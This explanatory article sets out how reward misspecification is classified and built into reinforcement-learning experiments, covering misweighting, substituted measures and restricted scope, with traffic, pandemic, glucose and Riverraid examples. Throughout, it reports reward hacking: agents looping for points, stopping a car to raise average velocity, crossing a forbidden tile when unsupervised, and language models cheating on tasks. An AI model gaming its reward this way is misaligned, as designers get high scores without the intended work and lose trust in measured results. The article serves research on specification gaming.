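# Types of Reward Misspecification in Experiments: Wrong Weights, Substituted Measures and Restricted Scope

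## What a misspecified reward is, and the three types

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward a designer uses to train an artificial agent and the reward that would match what the designer wants, where the mismatch changes which behaviour ranks higher. The term belongs to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score called the reward. An agent trained on a misspecified reward may score very well but do the job badly. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately built nine flawed rewards and sorted them into three types: misweighting, ontological misspecification and scope misspecification.

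### From reward to behaviour

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of accounts of surprising AI behaviour, explain reinforcement learning with a household robot that is learning to put away a mug. Placing the mug in the sink earns a positive reward and breaking it a negative one. At each step the robot observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward. The rule by which it chooses actions is its policy. In Pan and colleagues' experiments the policy is a neural network, which takes in an observation and puts out an action. Training runs the policy many times and adjusts the network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. The quantity that training pushes up is the expected sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less:

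J(π) = E[r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …]

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is an average over chance events, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The designer's wishes enter this sum only through the rewards. If the designer dislikes scratches on the cupboard but the reward has no term for them, scratching the cupboard does not lower a policy's score.

A reward thus amounts to a ranking of policies, and its numbers can be wrong without reversing that ranking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give the example of a robot cleaning a three-room house whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is incomplete, but it never scores a set of clean rooms above one the owner prefers. A reward that counts only the attic does make this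 error, because it gives 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one.

Skalse and colleagues call two rewards hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in strictly opposite orders. They prove that when the agent may use any policy, including policies that choose at random, every pair of rewards is hackable unless one of them is constant or both rank all policies alike. Almost any imperfect reward therefore ranks some policies in the opposite order from the one the designer intended. Whether this does harm depends on whether training leads the agent to those policies.

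### Proxies and reward hacking

The true reward measures what the designer wants, and the proxy reward is the one the agent trains on. Designers often have good reasons to use a proxy. In the dungeon game NetHack, the goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. A program can easily detect when a player succeeds, but Dharna and colleagues explain that success is so rare that an agent rewarded only for it has nothing to learn from. Researchers commonly train agents on the game score instead, which also goes up for killing monsters and collecting gold. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters over and over.

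Other goals are hard to write down at all. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) point out in *Correlated Proxies* that a reward for a self-driving car would have to cover arrival time, passenger comfort and traffic law. The designer would have to measure each of these and weigh them against one another.

A proxy usually looks sensible to the person who picks it. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that designers imagine some ordinary range of behaviour and choose a reward that tracks their goal within it. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for good traffic flow because, in normal driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. To make this precise, they start from a base policy, an ordinary and acceptable way of acting such as a standard model of human driving. They count a reward as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces.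 The correlation may not hold for driving that no ordinary driver would attempt, and training steers the agent towards such driving whenever it earns a high proxy reward.

Reward hacking occurs when an agent gains proxy reward through behaviour that lowers the true reward. The best-known case is a boat in the video game CoastRunners. Researchers trained an agent on the game's score, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, but on average it scored 20 percent higher than human players. Laidlaw and colleagues use the base policy as the point of comparison, so an agent has hacked its reward if optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward below what the base policy achieves. Under this definition, an agent that improves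 on the base policy by less than its designer hoped has not hacked its reward.

Outside the laboratory, nobody has the true reward written down, since a designer who had it could often train on it. An experimenter therefore chooses a reward and defines it as the true one. The agent trains on the proxy and never receives the true reward, which the experimenter uses only for scoring. The "true" reward in a traffic experiment need not include everything that matters in a real city, because the experiment tests how training on one known reward affects the score on another.

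### The three types

Pan and colleagues explain their types using the example of traffic control, where an agent drives some of the cars on a road and simulated humans drive the rest.

Misweighting occurs when the proxy and the true reward contain the same desiderata, the separate things the designer cares about, but give them different relative importance. Suppose a city wants short commutes and low carbon emissions, and its true reward combines commute time with a penalty on acceleration, because hard acceleration burns fuel. A proxy with both terms is misweighted if it penalises acceleration too lightly, so that a small saving in time can outweigh a lot of wasted fuel. A wrong weight does not always matter. In Skalse and colleagues' house-cleaning example, suppose the owner values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 2. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 for each room never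 reverses the owner's preferences. If the kitchen's value rises to 3, the proxy does reverse one, because it gives a reward of 2 for cleaning the attic and bedroom and only 1 for cleaning the kitchen alone, while the owner values the pair at 2.5 and the kitchen at 3.

In ontological misspecification, the proxy measures a different quantity to capture the same concept. "Congestion" can mean long commutes or low average velocity, so a designer who cares about commute time may reward high average velocity because the two seem equivalent. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* shows how these measures can conflict when cars merge onto a highway. The agent controls a car on the ramp, and when it merges, it slows the more numerous cars already on the highway. If it stops and never merges, average velocity rises, but so does average commute time, because one car is stuck.

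An invented example shows how average velocity, the proxy, can improve while the true reward, which depends on average trip time, gets much worse. Ten cars each have a kilometre to travel. If the tenth car merges and everyone slows to 15 metres per second, average velocity is 15 and each trip takes about 67 seconds. If the tenth car instead waits on the ramp for ten minutes while the other nine pass at 20 metres per second, average velocity during their passage is 18, a fifth higher. Nine trips now take 50 seconds, but the tenth takes almost eleven minutes, which raises the average trip time to about 110 seconds.

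In scope misspecification, the proxy measures the right quantity but in too few places, times or cases. A city might monitor velocity only on highways, for example, because monitoring every road would cost too much. An agent can then keep the highways fast by pushing congestion onto local streets, where slow traffic doesn't lower its reward. A reward can also cover too short a time, such as the first hour of traffic but not the jam that follows.

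### Sudden and gradual failure

Whether an agent finds the stopped-car trick depends on how capable it is. Pan and colleagues use the term optimization power for how large a space of policies the agent can effectively search. They vary it by changing the size of the neural network, the number of training steps, how finely the agent can set its actions, and how good its observations are. In the merging example, smaller networks let the car join the highway, while larger ones with the same proxy stop it on the ramp. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had already warned in *Specification gaming* (2020) that a very good algorithm may exploit a slight misspecification that a poorer one would miss, so the poorer algorithm can end up closer to what the designer intended.

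The change from merging to stopping is a phase transition, in which the agent suddenly switches to a different behaviour and true reward falls sharply as optimization power rises. In gradual degradation, true reward falls over a range of optimization power without an abrupt change in what the agent does. Both count as reward hacking, and Pan and colleagues found both. For instance, a proxy for controlling blood glucose lowered the true reward without any transition. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), which compares several ways of optimizing against a score, notes that a proxy can already have a large error near the behaviour where optimization starts, so a proxy does not have to work well at first.

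The difference between a phase transition and gradual degradation matters when deciding whether a more capable agent will be safe to use. A team might train five networks of increasing size, find that the true reward rises each time, and forecast that a sixth, larger network will do better still. If a phase transition lies between the fifth and the sixth, that forecast is badly wrong, and the five earlier measurements may give no sign of it. If the degradation is gradual, the team can detect the decline while it is still small, and either stop or repair the proxy. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from observed trends is not enough to ensure safety. Their example is worse than this hypothetical one, because a real designer usually sees only the proxy reward, which rises when the car stops.

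### Where the types came from

Pan and colleagues described reward hacking as "widely observed, but not yet systematically studied". Much of the evidence at the time was anecdotal. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 anecdotes by April 2020. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one but was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block upside down.

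*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) also presented small demonstrations, on grids of at most ten by ten cells. Each task has a visible reward and a hidden "performance function" that measures what the designers want. In one task, the short way to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. The agent is punished for stepping on the tile only when a supervisor is present, in half of the episodes, but the designers want it to behave the same in all of them. By the later definitions this looks like a scope error, since the penalty covers only some of the cases that matter. Two standard learning algorithms of the time optimized the visible rewards well but did poorly on the hidden functions. The gridworlds already used a proxy for training and a true reward for scoring, but they were deliberately minimal and meant to illustrate safety problems, not to measure how hacking grows with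 capability.

Theorists had drawn up classifications too, and *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* compares two of them. One distinguishes the designer's ideal objective, the stated objective, and the objective that the agent's behaviour reveals. The other lists four ways a proxy can diverge from its target under optimization.

Pan and colleagues introduced the three types "to help interpret" the nine proxies they had made across four simulated environments. The types classify proxies by how they differ from the true reward, and don't predict whether an agent will hack a proxy or how suddenly. Skalse and colleagues described Pan and colleagues' paper as "purely empirical" and believed it was the first peer-reviewed work devoted to reward hacking. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) still cites the types as a taxonomy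 of proxy misspecification.

An experimenter who wants to rely on the types needs to know whether two people would sort the same proxy in the same way. They might not, since monitoring only highways could also be described as giving local streets a weight of zero, which sounds like misweighting. It is also uncertain whether a proxy's type predicts how it will fail, for example whether an experimenter should expect a sudden collapse from an ontologically misspecified reward.

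It is also unclear whether the types apply to language models, which now account for much of the concern about reward hacking. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, cite developers' reports that recent frontier models hack their rewards, but Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Language models still fail in the older demonstrations. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the gridworlds to text and found that models took the shortcut across the forbidden tile whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden one. Training smaller models directly on the visible rewards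 widened the gap.

That experiment keeps a known true reward, so the three types apply to it as easily as to traffic. Most language-model training has no known true reward. A person, another model or a set of tests scores the output, and nobody can write down the reward that the score stands in for. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures by what the model exploits, from surface features such as length, through shortcuts in reasoning, to the evaluator and the surrounding software. Pan and colleagues instead sort them by the designer's error, and a single error, such as a test suite that checks too little, can allow several exploits.

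## How to decide which type a proxy belongs to

To sort a proxy, it helps to write out both rewards term by term. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum:

R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … = Σ wᵢφᵢ

Each φᵢ measures one desideratum, and its weight wᵢ sets how much that desideratum counts. Costs such as commute time enter with a minus sign. Pan and colleagues define their three types in words, and this notation formalises those definitions. Each type changes a different part of the sum:

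- Misweighting changes the weights, so the proxy is Σ vᵢφᵢ. The proportions have to differ, since doubling every weight leaves the ranking of policies as it was.
- Ontological misspecification replaces some φⱼ with another measure ψⱼ, so wⱼφⱼ becomes wⱼψⱼ.
- Scope misspecification multiplies φⱼ by an indicator, 1_D, which equals 1 inside the monitored domain D and 0 outside it.

If φⱼ is a total, such as delay summed over all roads, the indicator goes inside the sum, so the proxy adds up delay only on the roads in D. If φⱼ is an average, restricting the domain also changes the divisor, and an agent can improve the average by keeping slow cars out of D.

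Many hand-written rewards have this linear form. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications that trained driving agents by reinforcement learning. Eight of them described how the reward was designed, and in all eight the researchers wrote a linear reward, then adjusted its weights or terms by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably. A reward with a curve or a threshold can often take the same form if that part goes inside one of the φᵢ.

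### A sorting procedure

1. List what the designer cares about, with one entry per concern, and note how the true reward measures each. Do this before looking at the proxy.
2. Pair each term of the proxy with the entry it is meant to serve. Set aside any term, on either side, that has no partner.
3. For each pair, check whether both terms compute the same quantity. If they don't, the difference is ontological.
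4. If they do, check whether both count it over the same places, times and cases. If the proxy counts it over fewer, the difference is one of scope.
5. Compare the weights of the pairs that remain. If the proportions differ, the proxy is misweighted.

Weights come last because a weight only has meaning with a unit. A weight of 1 on minutes of commute time and a weight of 1 on metres per second look equal, but that doesn't show whether the designer kept the same priorities.

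### The labels depend on the list

The first step matters most, because the label depends on which features are on the list. Suppose the list contains both commute time and average velocity. The true reward gives commute time a weight of w and velocity a weight of zero, and the proxy does the reverse. Both rewards then use the same features with different weights, so the standard example of an ontological error becomes a misweighting. Such a list is natural. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* suggests commute time, vehicle speed, acceleration and the distance between cars as features for a traffic reward, yet it classifies the swap of velocity for commute time as ontological.

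A scope error can also be described as a wrong weight if "delay" is split into separate entries for highways and local streets, because the proxy then gives one of them no weight. Shortening the list has the opposite effect. If a designer combines time and fuel into a single concern called "trip cost", a wrong balance between the two can be described as a faulty measure of trip cost, which sounds like an ontological error.

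With a long enough list, every difference between two linear rewards is a difference in weights. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses this to simplify its mathematics. It writes a misspecified reward as

r = αq + (1 − α)s

where q is the true acceptability of an output and s is a spurious feature that people's recorded preferences happen to favour. The single number α then describes how well the reward is aligned. This is convenient for studying how optimization magnifies an error, but it hides whether the designer chose a bad number, measured the wrong thing or looked in too few places.

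The best way to draw up the list is to include concerns and leave out quantities that are merely measurable. Commute time gets an entry because the city's residents mind long commutes. Velocity gets one only if someone values speed for itself, and local streets get their own only if the designer values a minute of delay there differently from a minute on the highway. With the list drawn up this way, each type also has a different repair: changing a number for wrong weights, measuring something else for substituted measures, and measuring in more places for restricted scope.

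The choice of feature list can affect how well an algorithm performs as well as how a proxy is classified, because an algorithm that varies only the weights on listed features cannot account for a feature that isn't listed. Liu, Sun and Zheng trained one version of their method against the worst possible weighting of a known set of features. Its performance declined when they scored it on features from the true reward, some of which had been missing during training. The performance of a version that assumed no feature list declined very little.

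### The disputed labels

Several of the labels in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* are hard to defend under the paper's own definitions.

In the COVID environment, an agent sets the strictness of social distancing in a simulated population. The true reward balances health, economic and political costs. Pan and colleagues classify a proxy that ignores political cost as ontological. Laidlaw and colleagues, who reused the environment, write only that the proxy omits this cost. The political term has a positive weight in the true reward and a weight of zero in the proxy, so in the notation above the proxy is misweighted. Pan and colleagues use the label "misweighting" for another COVID proxy, which penalises health costs too lightly. It is odd to treat shrinking a weight to zero as a different type of error from shrinking it to a thousandth of its value.

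Any two weightings of the same costs are two measures of good pandemic policy. So if the COVID proxy counted as ontological because both rewards measure that concept, one of them without politics, every misweighting would count as ontological too. Liu, Sun and Zheng keep the label by widening the definition to include any proxy that captures the right goal with "different or incomplete features". That wording covers the COVID proxy, but it also covers any proxy with a term missing.

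In the glucose environment, an agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Pan and colleagues take the expected cost of treatment as the true reward and a medical index of the risk of dangerously low blood sugar as the proxy. The cost includes hospital visits as well as insulin. The risk index can stand in for the cost of hospital visits, and this substitution makes the ontological label easier to understand, although health and money are arguably separate concerns and a patient might care about both. The proxy has no term for the cost of insulin, which looks like the COVID case again. This omission matters because Pan and colleagues object to a treatment that lowers risk by using more insulin.

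Later papers that use the "glucose" environment reverse the two rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues treat the patient's health risk as the true reward and the monetary cost of insulin as the proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng do the same, but still call the error ontological. Laidlaw and colleagues can count cost as a proxy because it correlates with health under their base policy, but that correlation doesn't make cost and health measures of the same concept. Anyone comparing results from this environment should check which reward was the true one.

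The Atari game Riverraid raises a similar doubt. The player flies a plane over a river and scores points by destroying enemies and passing checkpoints. The true reward is the game score, and the "pacifist" proxy rewards the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Survival and score might both measure how well someone plays, so the ontological label fits the survival part of the proxy. But the penalty on shooting is an extra term that doesn't measure anything the score counts, and it discourages an action that earns points.

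Classifying new proxies is no easier. Liu, Sun and Zheng apply the scope label to a gridworld in which a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy adds a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler, but that bonus is an added term, and the proxy still counts every tomato. Laidlaw and colleagues instead describe the same task as one in which all the tomatoes appear to be watered when the robot is at the sprinkler. On that description, the proxy counts tomatoes that look watered, which is a substituted measure. Liu, Sun and Zheng also apply the scope label to a small language model that replaces a larger one as a judge of written responses, because the small model has limited capacity to evaluate. But the small model scores every response it receives, so it has no unmonitored region in the ordinary sense. Readers could reasonably choose different labels for at least these two proxies.

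### Does a missing desideratum need its own type?

The COVID and glucose disputes are each about a concern that the proxy leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this error mathematically. In the model, the state of the world s has L attributes that a person cares about, and the person's utility U rises with each of them. The constraint C(s) ≤ 0 represents limited resources, and C also rises with each attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. A robot optimizes a proxy that rises with J of the attributes, where J < L, and ignores the others.

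They prove in their first theorem that if the optimization settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy ignores ends at its minimum. If an ignored attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so the state would not be final.

This need not be a disaster, because the floor may be tolerable. By the main theorem, the loss becomes unlimited if, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Then for any u, however low, there is a floor low enough that optimizing the proxy eventually brings utility down to u or below, whichever attributes the proxy includes and however the robot optimizes. The compactness condition is also necessary for this general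 guarantee.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a simpler set of conditions that ensures compactness. U and C must each be a sum of separate terms, one per attribute. Raising an attribute by one unit must use at least some minimum amount of resources. The utility gained per unit of resource must never increase as an attribute grows, and must shrink towards zero.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. When the system optimizes only ad revenue and engagement quality, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls.

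To see why, suppose revenue and engagement start at 2, and diversity and well-being at 6, so that utility is 16. No attribute can fall below zero. The system raises revenue and engagement together, first with spare resources and then by taking equally from diversity and well-being. Utility peaks at 20, when all four attributes stand at 5. The proxy can still rise, so the system continues until revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 and the other two reach zero. Utility is then about 14.1, less than at the start.

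If the proxy gave diversity and well-being a weight of 0.1, utility would end at about 15.5. So with a floor at zero, omitting an attribute has much the same effect as giving it an extremely wrong weight. The effects differ when an attribute can become very bad. Under the simpler conditions above, if a proxy gives every term of U a positive weight, lowering the floors eventually stops changing the state that maximizes the proxy, so the loss has a limit. If one weight is exactly zero, lowering the floors can increase the loss without limit.

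An omission also allows different remedies. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot keeps every unmentioned attribute at its starting value, a suitable proxy rises only when utility rises. They admit that this is hard when the unmentioned attributes are numerous and unknown. In their model, the person can also change the proxy as the state of the world changes.

The main argument against treating omission as a separate type is that it would apply to almost every proxy outside the laboratory. Knox and colleagues list eight attributes that matter in driving, and point out that measures such as miles per collision cover only two. They make missing attributes one of their eight "sanity checks" for rewards, but treat a failure as a warning sign, not proof of a fault. The objection is weaker in an experiment, because the experimenter has stipulated the true reward and can identify exactly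 which terms are missing. It therefore seems worth recording omission under its own name, while keeping the published label when comparing results with those of Pan and colleagues.

The same applies to added terms. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 publications used reward shaping, which means rewarding behaviour that the designers thought would lead to good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. Shaping can backfire, for instance when a penalty on lane changes discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Pan and colleagues, however, use a traffic proxy that "underpenalizes" lane changes, which assumes that the penalty belongs in the true reward. The same penalty can thus be part of the true reward in one experiment and a shaping term in another.

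Duplicate terms are easier to classify. If a reward penalises both collisions and repair costs, it counts damage to the agent's own car twice. The collision penalty also covers outcomes such as harm to pedestrians, and the repair penalty covers others such as ordinary wear. Separating these outcomes shows that the reward is misweighted, because it gives damage to the car too much weight.

### Mixed cases

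When a proxy fits more than one type, listing its differences from the true reward doesn't show which one matters. Misspecification concerns how the reward ranks policies, so the proxy can be classified by the difference that changes that ranking. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts reward errors by their effect on training, which is separate from how the proxy was built.

Knox and colleagues tested orderings directly. They compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with a car that stays safely parked. Nine published rewards gave enough detail for the calculation, and seven of them scored the crash higher. For a finer test, they found the probability p of a successful trip at which a reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked:

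G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

Suppose a reward gives 10 for arriving, −5 for crashing and 0 for staying parked. Driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when the probability of arriving is 1/3, so the reward favours driving even when almost two trips in three end in a crash. This reward has terms for both arriving and crashing, so the fault is in their relative weights. None of the nine published rewards required safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, although one came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

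The size of the difference between a proxy and the true reward is a poor guide to its importance. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching the final goal earns a large reward M but also keeps the agent in an ordinary state for a very long time. If a proxy gives a reward of M/20 for staying at a stepping stone towards the goal, where the true reward is −1, the best policy under the proxy is to stay there.

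The table gives the name for each difference taken singly.

| Difference from the true reward | Form in the proxy | Name | Direct repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative importance | vᵢφᵢ in place of wᵢφᵢ | Misweighting | Correct the weights |
| Quantity measured | wⱼψⱼ in place of wⱼφⱼ | Ontological | Measure the intended quantity |
| Places, times or cases counted | wⱼ1_Dφⱼ in place of wⱼφⱼ | Scope | Extend the measurement |
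| Missing concern | No term for φⱼ | Omission; a zero weight in the algebra, "ontological" in the COVID experiment | Add the term |
| Extra concern | A term with no partner in R | Addition | Remove the term |

A mixed case calls for recording every difference between the proxy and the true reward, then naming the one that changes the ranking of policies. The test for this compares the policy the agent learned with an acceptable alternative, such as the base policy. It applies each difference to the true reward on its own and checks whether the ranking of the two policies reverses.

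One of Pan and colleagues' proxies changes both the quantity measured and the domain. They classify it as a scope error and describe it as monitoring velocity near the merge, but they give the traffic objective as reducing commute time and acceleration. The invented ten-car road from the previous section can be used to test each change separately. Waiting on the ramp raised average velocity there but lengthened the average trip, so substituting velocity for travel time is enough to reverse the ranking. If travel time is kept but measured only on the highway, a trip takes 50 seconds if the tenth car waits and 67 if it merges, so waiting ranks higher again because the ten minutes on the ramp no longer count. Since either change reverses the ranking, the record should name both.

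If the monitored area included the ramp, the wait would count and the restriction would no longer reverse the order. The proxy would then be ontological, with a harmless limit on its scope. Sometimes only a combination of differences reverses the order, and the record should include that combination.

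## How each type is built into an experiment

The surest way to avoid a mixed case is to choose an environment, define a true reward for it, and change that reward in one respect to make the proxy. A few calculations can then show whether the change matters. The experimenter next decides which part of optimization power to vary, trains agents on the proxy, and scores them on the true reward.

### Choosing an environment

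The designer's goals must conflict in the environment. If one way of driving gave both the shortest commutes and the gentlest acceleration, it would be best under any positive weights, and an agent that maximised a misweighted proxy would still do what the designer wanted. The agent also needs a way to exploit the proxy. A simulator that kept every car moving, for instance, would prevent the agent from exploiting it by stopping a car.

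Pan and colleagues chose four environments, looking for ones where an agent must balance several goals at once and where the actions, observations and dynamics are complex.

The traffic environment runs on Flow, which extends the road simulator SUMO. The simulated human drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard approximation in which each driver goes as fast as possible but slows down when too close to the car in front. The agent receives the position and velocity of each car it controls and of the cars immediately ahead and behind, and sets the acceleration of its own cars. On one road layout, cars merge from a ramp. On another, one to four of the agent's cars and 10 to 20 human-driven cars pass through a bottleneck, where four lanes narrow to two and then to one.

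The COVID environment simulates an epidemic in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. People move from susceptible to exposed, then infected, then recovered. Social distancing has five stages. Each day the agent receives test results, but not the true number of infections, and then raises, lowers or keeps the current stage.

In the glucose environment, the simulated patient eats meals and wears a monitor that gives noisy readings. Every five minutes, the agent sees the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses and decides how much insulin to give. In the fourth environment, Riverraid, the agent sees the game's raw pixels and chooses among 18 actions that move the plane or shoot.

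### Stipulating the true reward

The true reward needs exact terms and weights because the experimenter scores every agent with it. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* describes its rewards in words, without weights, but Liu, Sun and Zheng publish the weights for their versions. Their true reward for the merging task combines commute time, acceleration and headway (the gap to the car in front), with weights of 1, 1 and 0.1. The proxy replaces commute time with velocity and keeps the same weights.

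Their true reward for the pandemic has four terms. Written as costs, it is

R = −(10·I + 10·P + 0.1·S + 0.01·C)

Here, I is the level of infection, P is political cost, S is the strictness of the current stage, and C is the abruptness of changes between stages. The proxy omits only P.

A term's influence depends on both its weight and how much its measure varies from one policy to another. The weight on infection is a thousand times the weight on abrupt changes, but the simulator measures the two on different scales, so infection does not necessarily matter a thousand times as much.

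In the glucose experiment, the weights in the true reward are prices. Pan and colleagues put the average cost of an emergency-room visit for dangerously low blood sugar at $1,350 and that of a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin. A treatment that uses more than 4,200 extra units for each visit it prevents lowers the true reward, even though it makes the patient safer.

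A true reward also has to cover runs that end early. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), which still uses the traffic, pandemic and glucose environments, treats the patient's death as a separate case in a glucose reward. Without such a case, an agent that is penalized at every step could get a higher total reward by ending the run sooner. The paper also specifies two true rewards for each environment. Repeating an experiment with a second true reward is a good way to test whether a result depends on one set of priorities.

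### Altering one thing

Once the pandemic reward is on paper, each type takes a single edit. The following three proxies are invented:

- Misweighting: lower the weight on infection from 10 to 1.
- Ontological: replace the level of infection with the number of positive tests.
- Scope: keep the level of infection, but count it only during the first hundred days of a 200-day run.

An agent trained on the third proxy could lift restrictions shortly before day 100, since later infections would cost it nothing.

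Substituting a measure takes more care than the other two edits, because the new measure has its own units. To keep a term about as influential as before, the experimenter can rescale its weight:

v = w·σ(φ)/σ(ψ)

Here w is the weight on the old measure φ, v is the weight on the new measure ψ, and each σ is a standard deviation under the base policy. Suppose the standard deviation in ordinary driving is 6 seconds for commute time and 2 metres per second for velocity. A weight of 1 on commute time then corresponds to a weight of 3 on velocity. If the experimenter kept the weight at 1, traffic flow would count for only a third as much against acceleration, so the proxy would be misweighted as well as ontological. The traffic proxy in Liu, Sun and Zheng's experiments keeps its weight at 1, but whether this preserves the balance between flow and acceleration depends on how the simulator scales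 the two measures.

The table lists the nine proxies that Pan and colleagues built, under the types they assigned.

| Type | Environment | True reward | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | Traffic | Short commutes, low acceleration | Penalises acceleration too lightly |
| Misweighting | Traffic | Short commutes, low acceleration | Penalises lane changes too lightly |
| Misweighting | COVID | Low economic, health and political costs | Penalises health costs too lightly |
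| Misweighting | Riverraid | Long survival with smooth movement | Penalises jerky movement too lightly |
| Ontological | Traffic | Short commutes, low acceleration | Velocity replaces commute time |
| Ontological | COVID | Low economic, health and political costs | Ignores political cost |
| Ontological | Riverraid | Game score | Survival with as little shooting as possible |
| Ontological | Glucose | Low expected cost of treatment | Low risk of dangerously low blood sugar |
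| Scope | Traffic | Short commutes, low acceleration | Velocity, monitored only near the merge |

Only one proxy represents the scope type, and the glucose environment has only an ontological proxy, so any apparent difference between types could come from the environments instead. An experimenter comparing types would do better to build all three in each environment, starting from the same true reward. The two Riverraid proxies have different true rewards: survival and smooth movement for one, and the game score for the other. The glucose entry is also easy to misread in the original paper, because the summary of the proxies gives the objective as minimising health risk, while the text gives the true reward as cost.

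### Checking the proxy by hand

A proxy reward can do harm only if it ranks some bad policy above a good one. The experimenter can test for this before training by writing down an acceptable policy and a suspected exploit, then scoring each under the proxy and true rewards.

In an example with invented figures, 20 cars are on a highway and one is on the ramp, and each has a kilometre to travel. If the ramp car merges, it drives at 20 metres per second and the highway cars slow to 27. If it stops, it stays on the ramp until the run ends at 300 seconds, and the highway cars drive at 30 metres per second.

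| | Ramp car merges | Ramp car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Mean velocity | 26.7 m/s | 28.6 m/s |
| Mean commute | 37.7 s | 46.0 s |

Stopping scores higher than merging on the proxy, mean velocity, but lower on the true reward, which depends on mean commute. In ordinary merging, the two rewards rise together. If every car drove 10 percent faster, mean velocity would rise to 29.3 and the mean commute would fall to 34.2 seconds.

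The result depends on the number of highway cars, n. Mean velocity is higher when the ramp car stops if

30n > 27n + 20

which is true from n = 7 upward. The mean commute is shorter when the ramp car stops if

33.3n + 300 < 37.0n + 50

which is true only from n = 68 upward. The two rewards therefore disagree for any number of highway cars from 7 to 67. Below that range both prefer merging, so a simulation with five highway cars would never reward this trick, however large the network. Above it, the small savings for all the other drivers outweigh one driver's long wait, and stopping is what the true reward asks for.

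The time limit also matters, because it caps how much true reward can be lost to the wait. With 20 highway cars, stopping lowers the true reward only if the limit is longer than about 124 seconds, so the same proxy would look harmless in a two-minute run.

For a misweighted proxy, the same kind of comparison gives the weight at which the ranking flips. Suppose a smooth driving policy has an average commute of 40 seconds and an acceleration penalty of 10, while a rough one has a commute of 37 seconds and an acceleration penalty of 16. If the true weight on acceleration is 1, the totals are 50 and 53, so the smooth policy is better. The rough policy saves 3 seconds but adds 6 to the acceleration penalty, so it ranks first once the weight falls below 3/6, or 0.5. A proxy with a weight of 0.8 is misweighted but still ranks these two policies correctly. An experimenter who wants to show harm from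 misweighting should set the weight well below 0.5.

These comparisons should cover whole runs, because rewards that look sensible at a single step can add up to something the designer didn't intend. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, attribute many cases of reward hacking to people misjudging the cumulative effect of small rewards. The check tests only the exploits the experimenter has thought of, so passing it doesn't show that a proxy is safe.

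### Checking that the proxy is reasonable

It is also possible to build a proxy that fails too easily. An agent trained on the negative of the true reward would do terribly, but nobody would choose that reward as a stand-in for the real goal. Laidlaw and colleagues use this example to argue that a definition of reward hacking has to separate reasonable proxies from rewards that never tracked the goal. Their test is the correlation between the two rewards under a base policy:

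r = E[ (P − P̄)/σ_P · (R − R̄)/σ_R ]

P and R are the proxy and true rewards for one step, P̄ and R̄ are their averages, and σ_P and σ_R are their standard deviations. The averages, standard deviations and expectation E are taken over the situations and actions that the base policy produces, with later steps weighted less. P is a correlated proxy if r is greater than zero.

The test therefore needs a base policy for each environment. For traffic, Laidlaw and colleagues generated data from the Intelligent Driver Model and trained a network to imitate it. For glucose, the network imitated a conventional controller tuned by the simulator's designers. For the pandemic, it imitated a mixture of hand-written strategies and strategies that governments had used. The proxies in all these environments passed the test.

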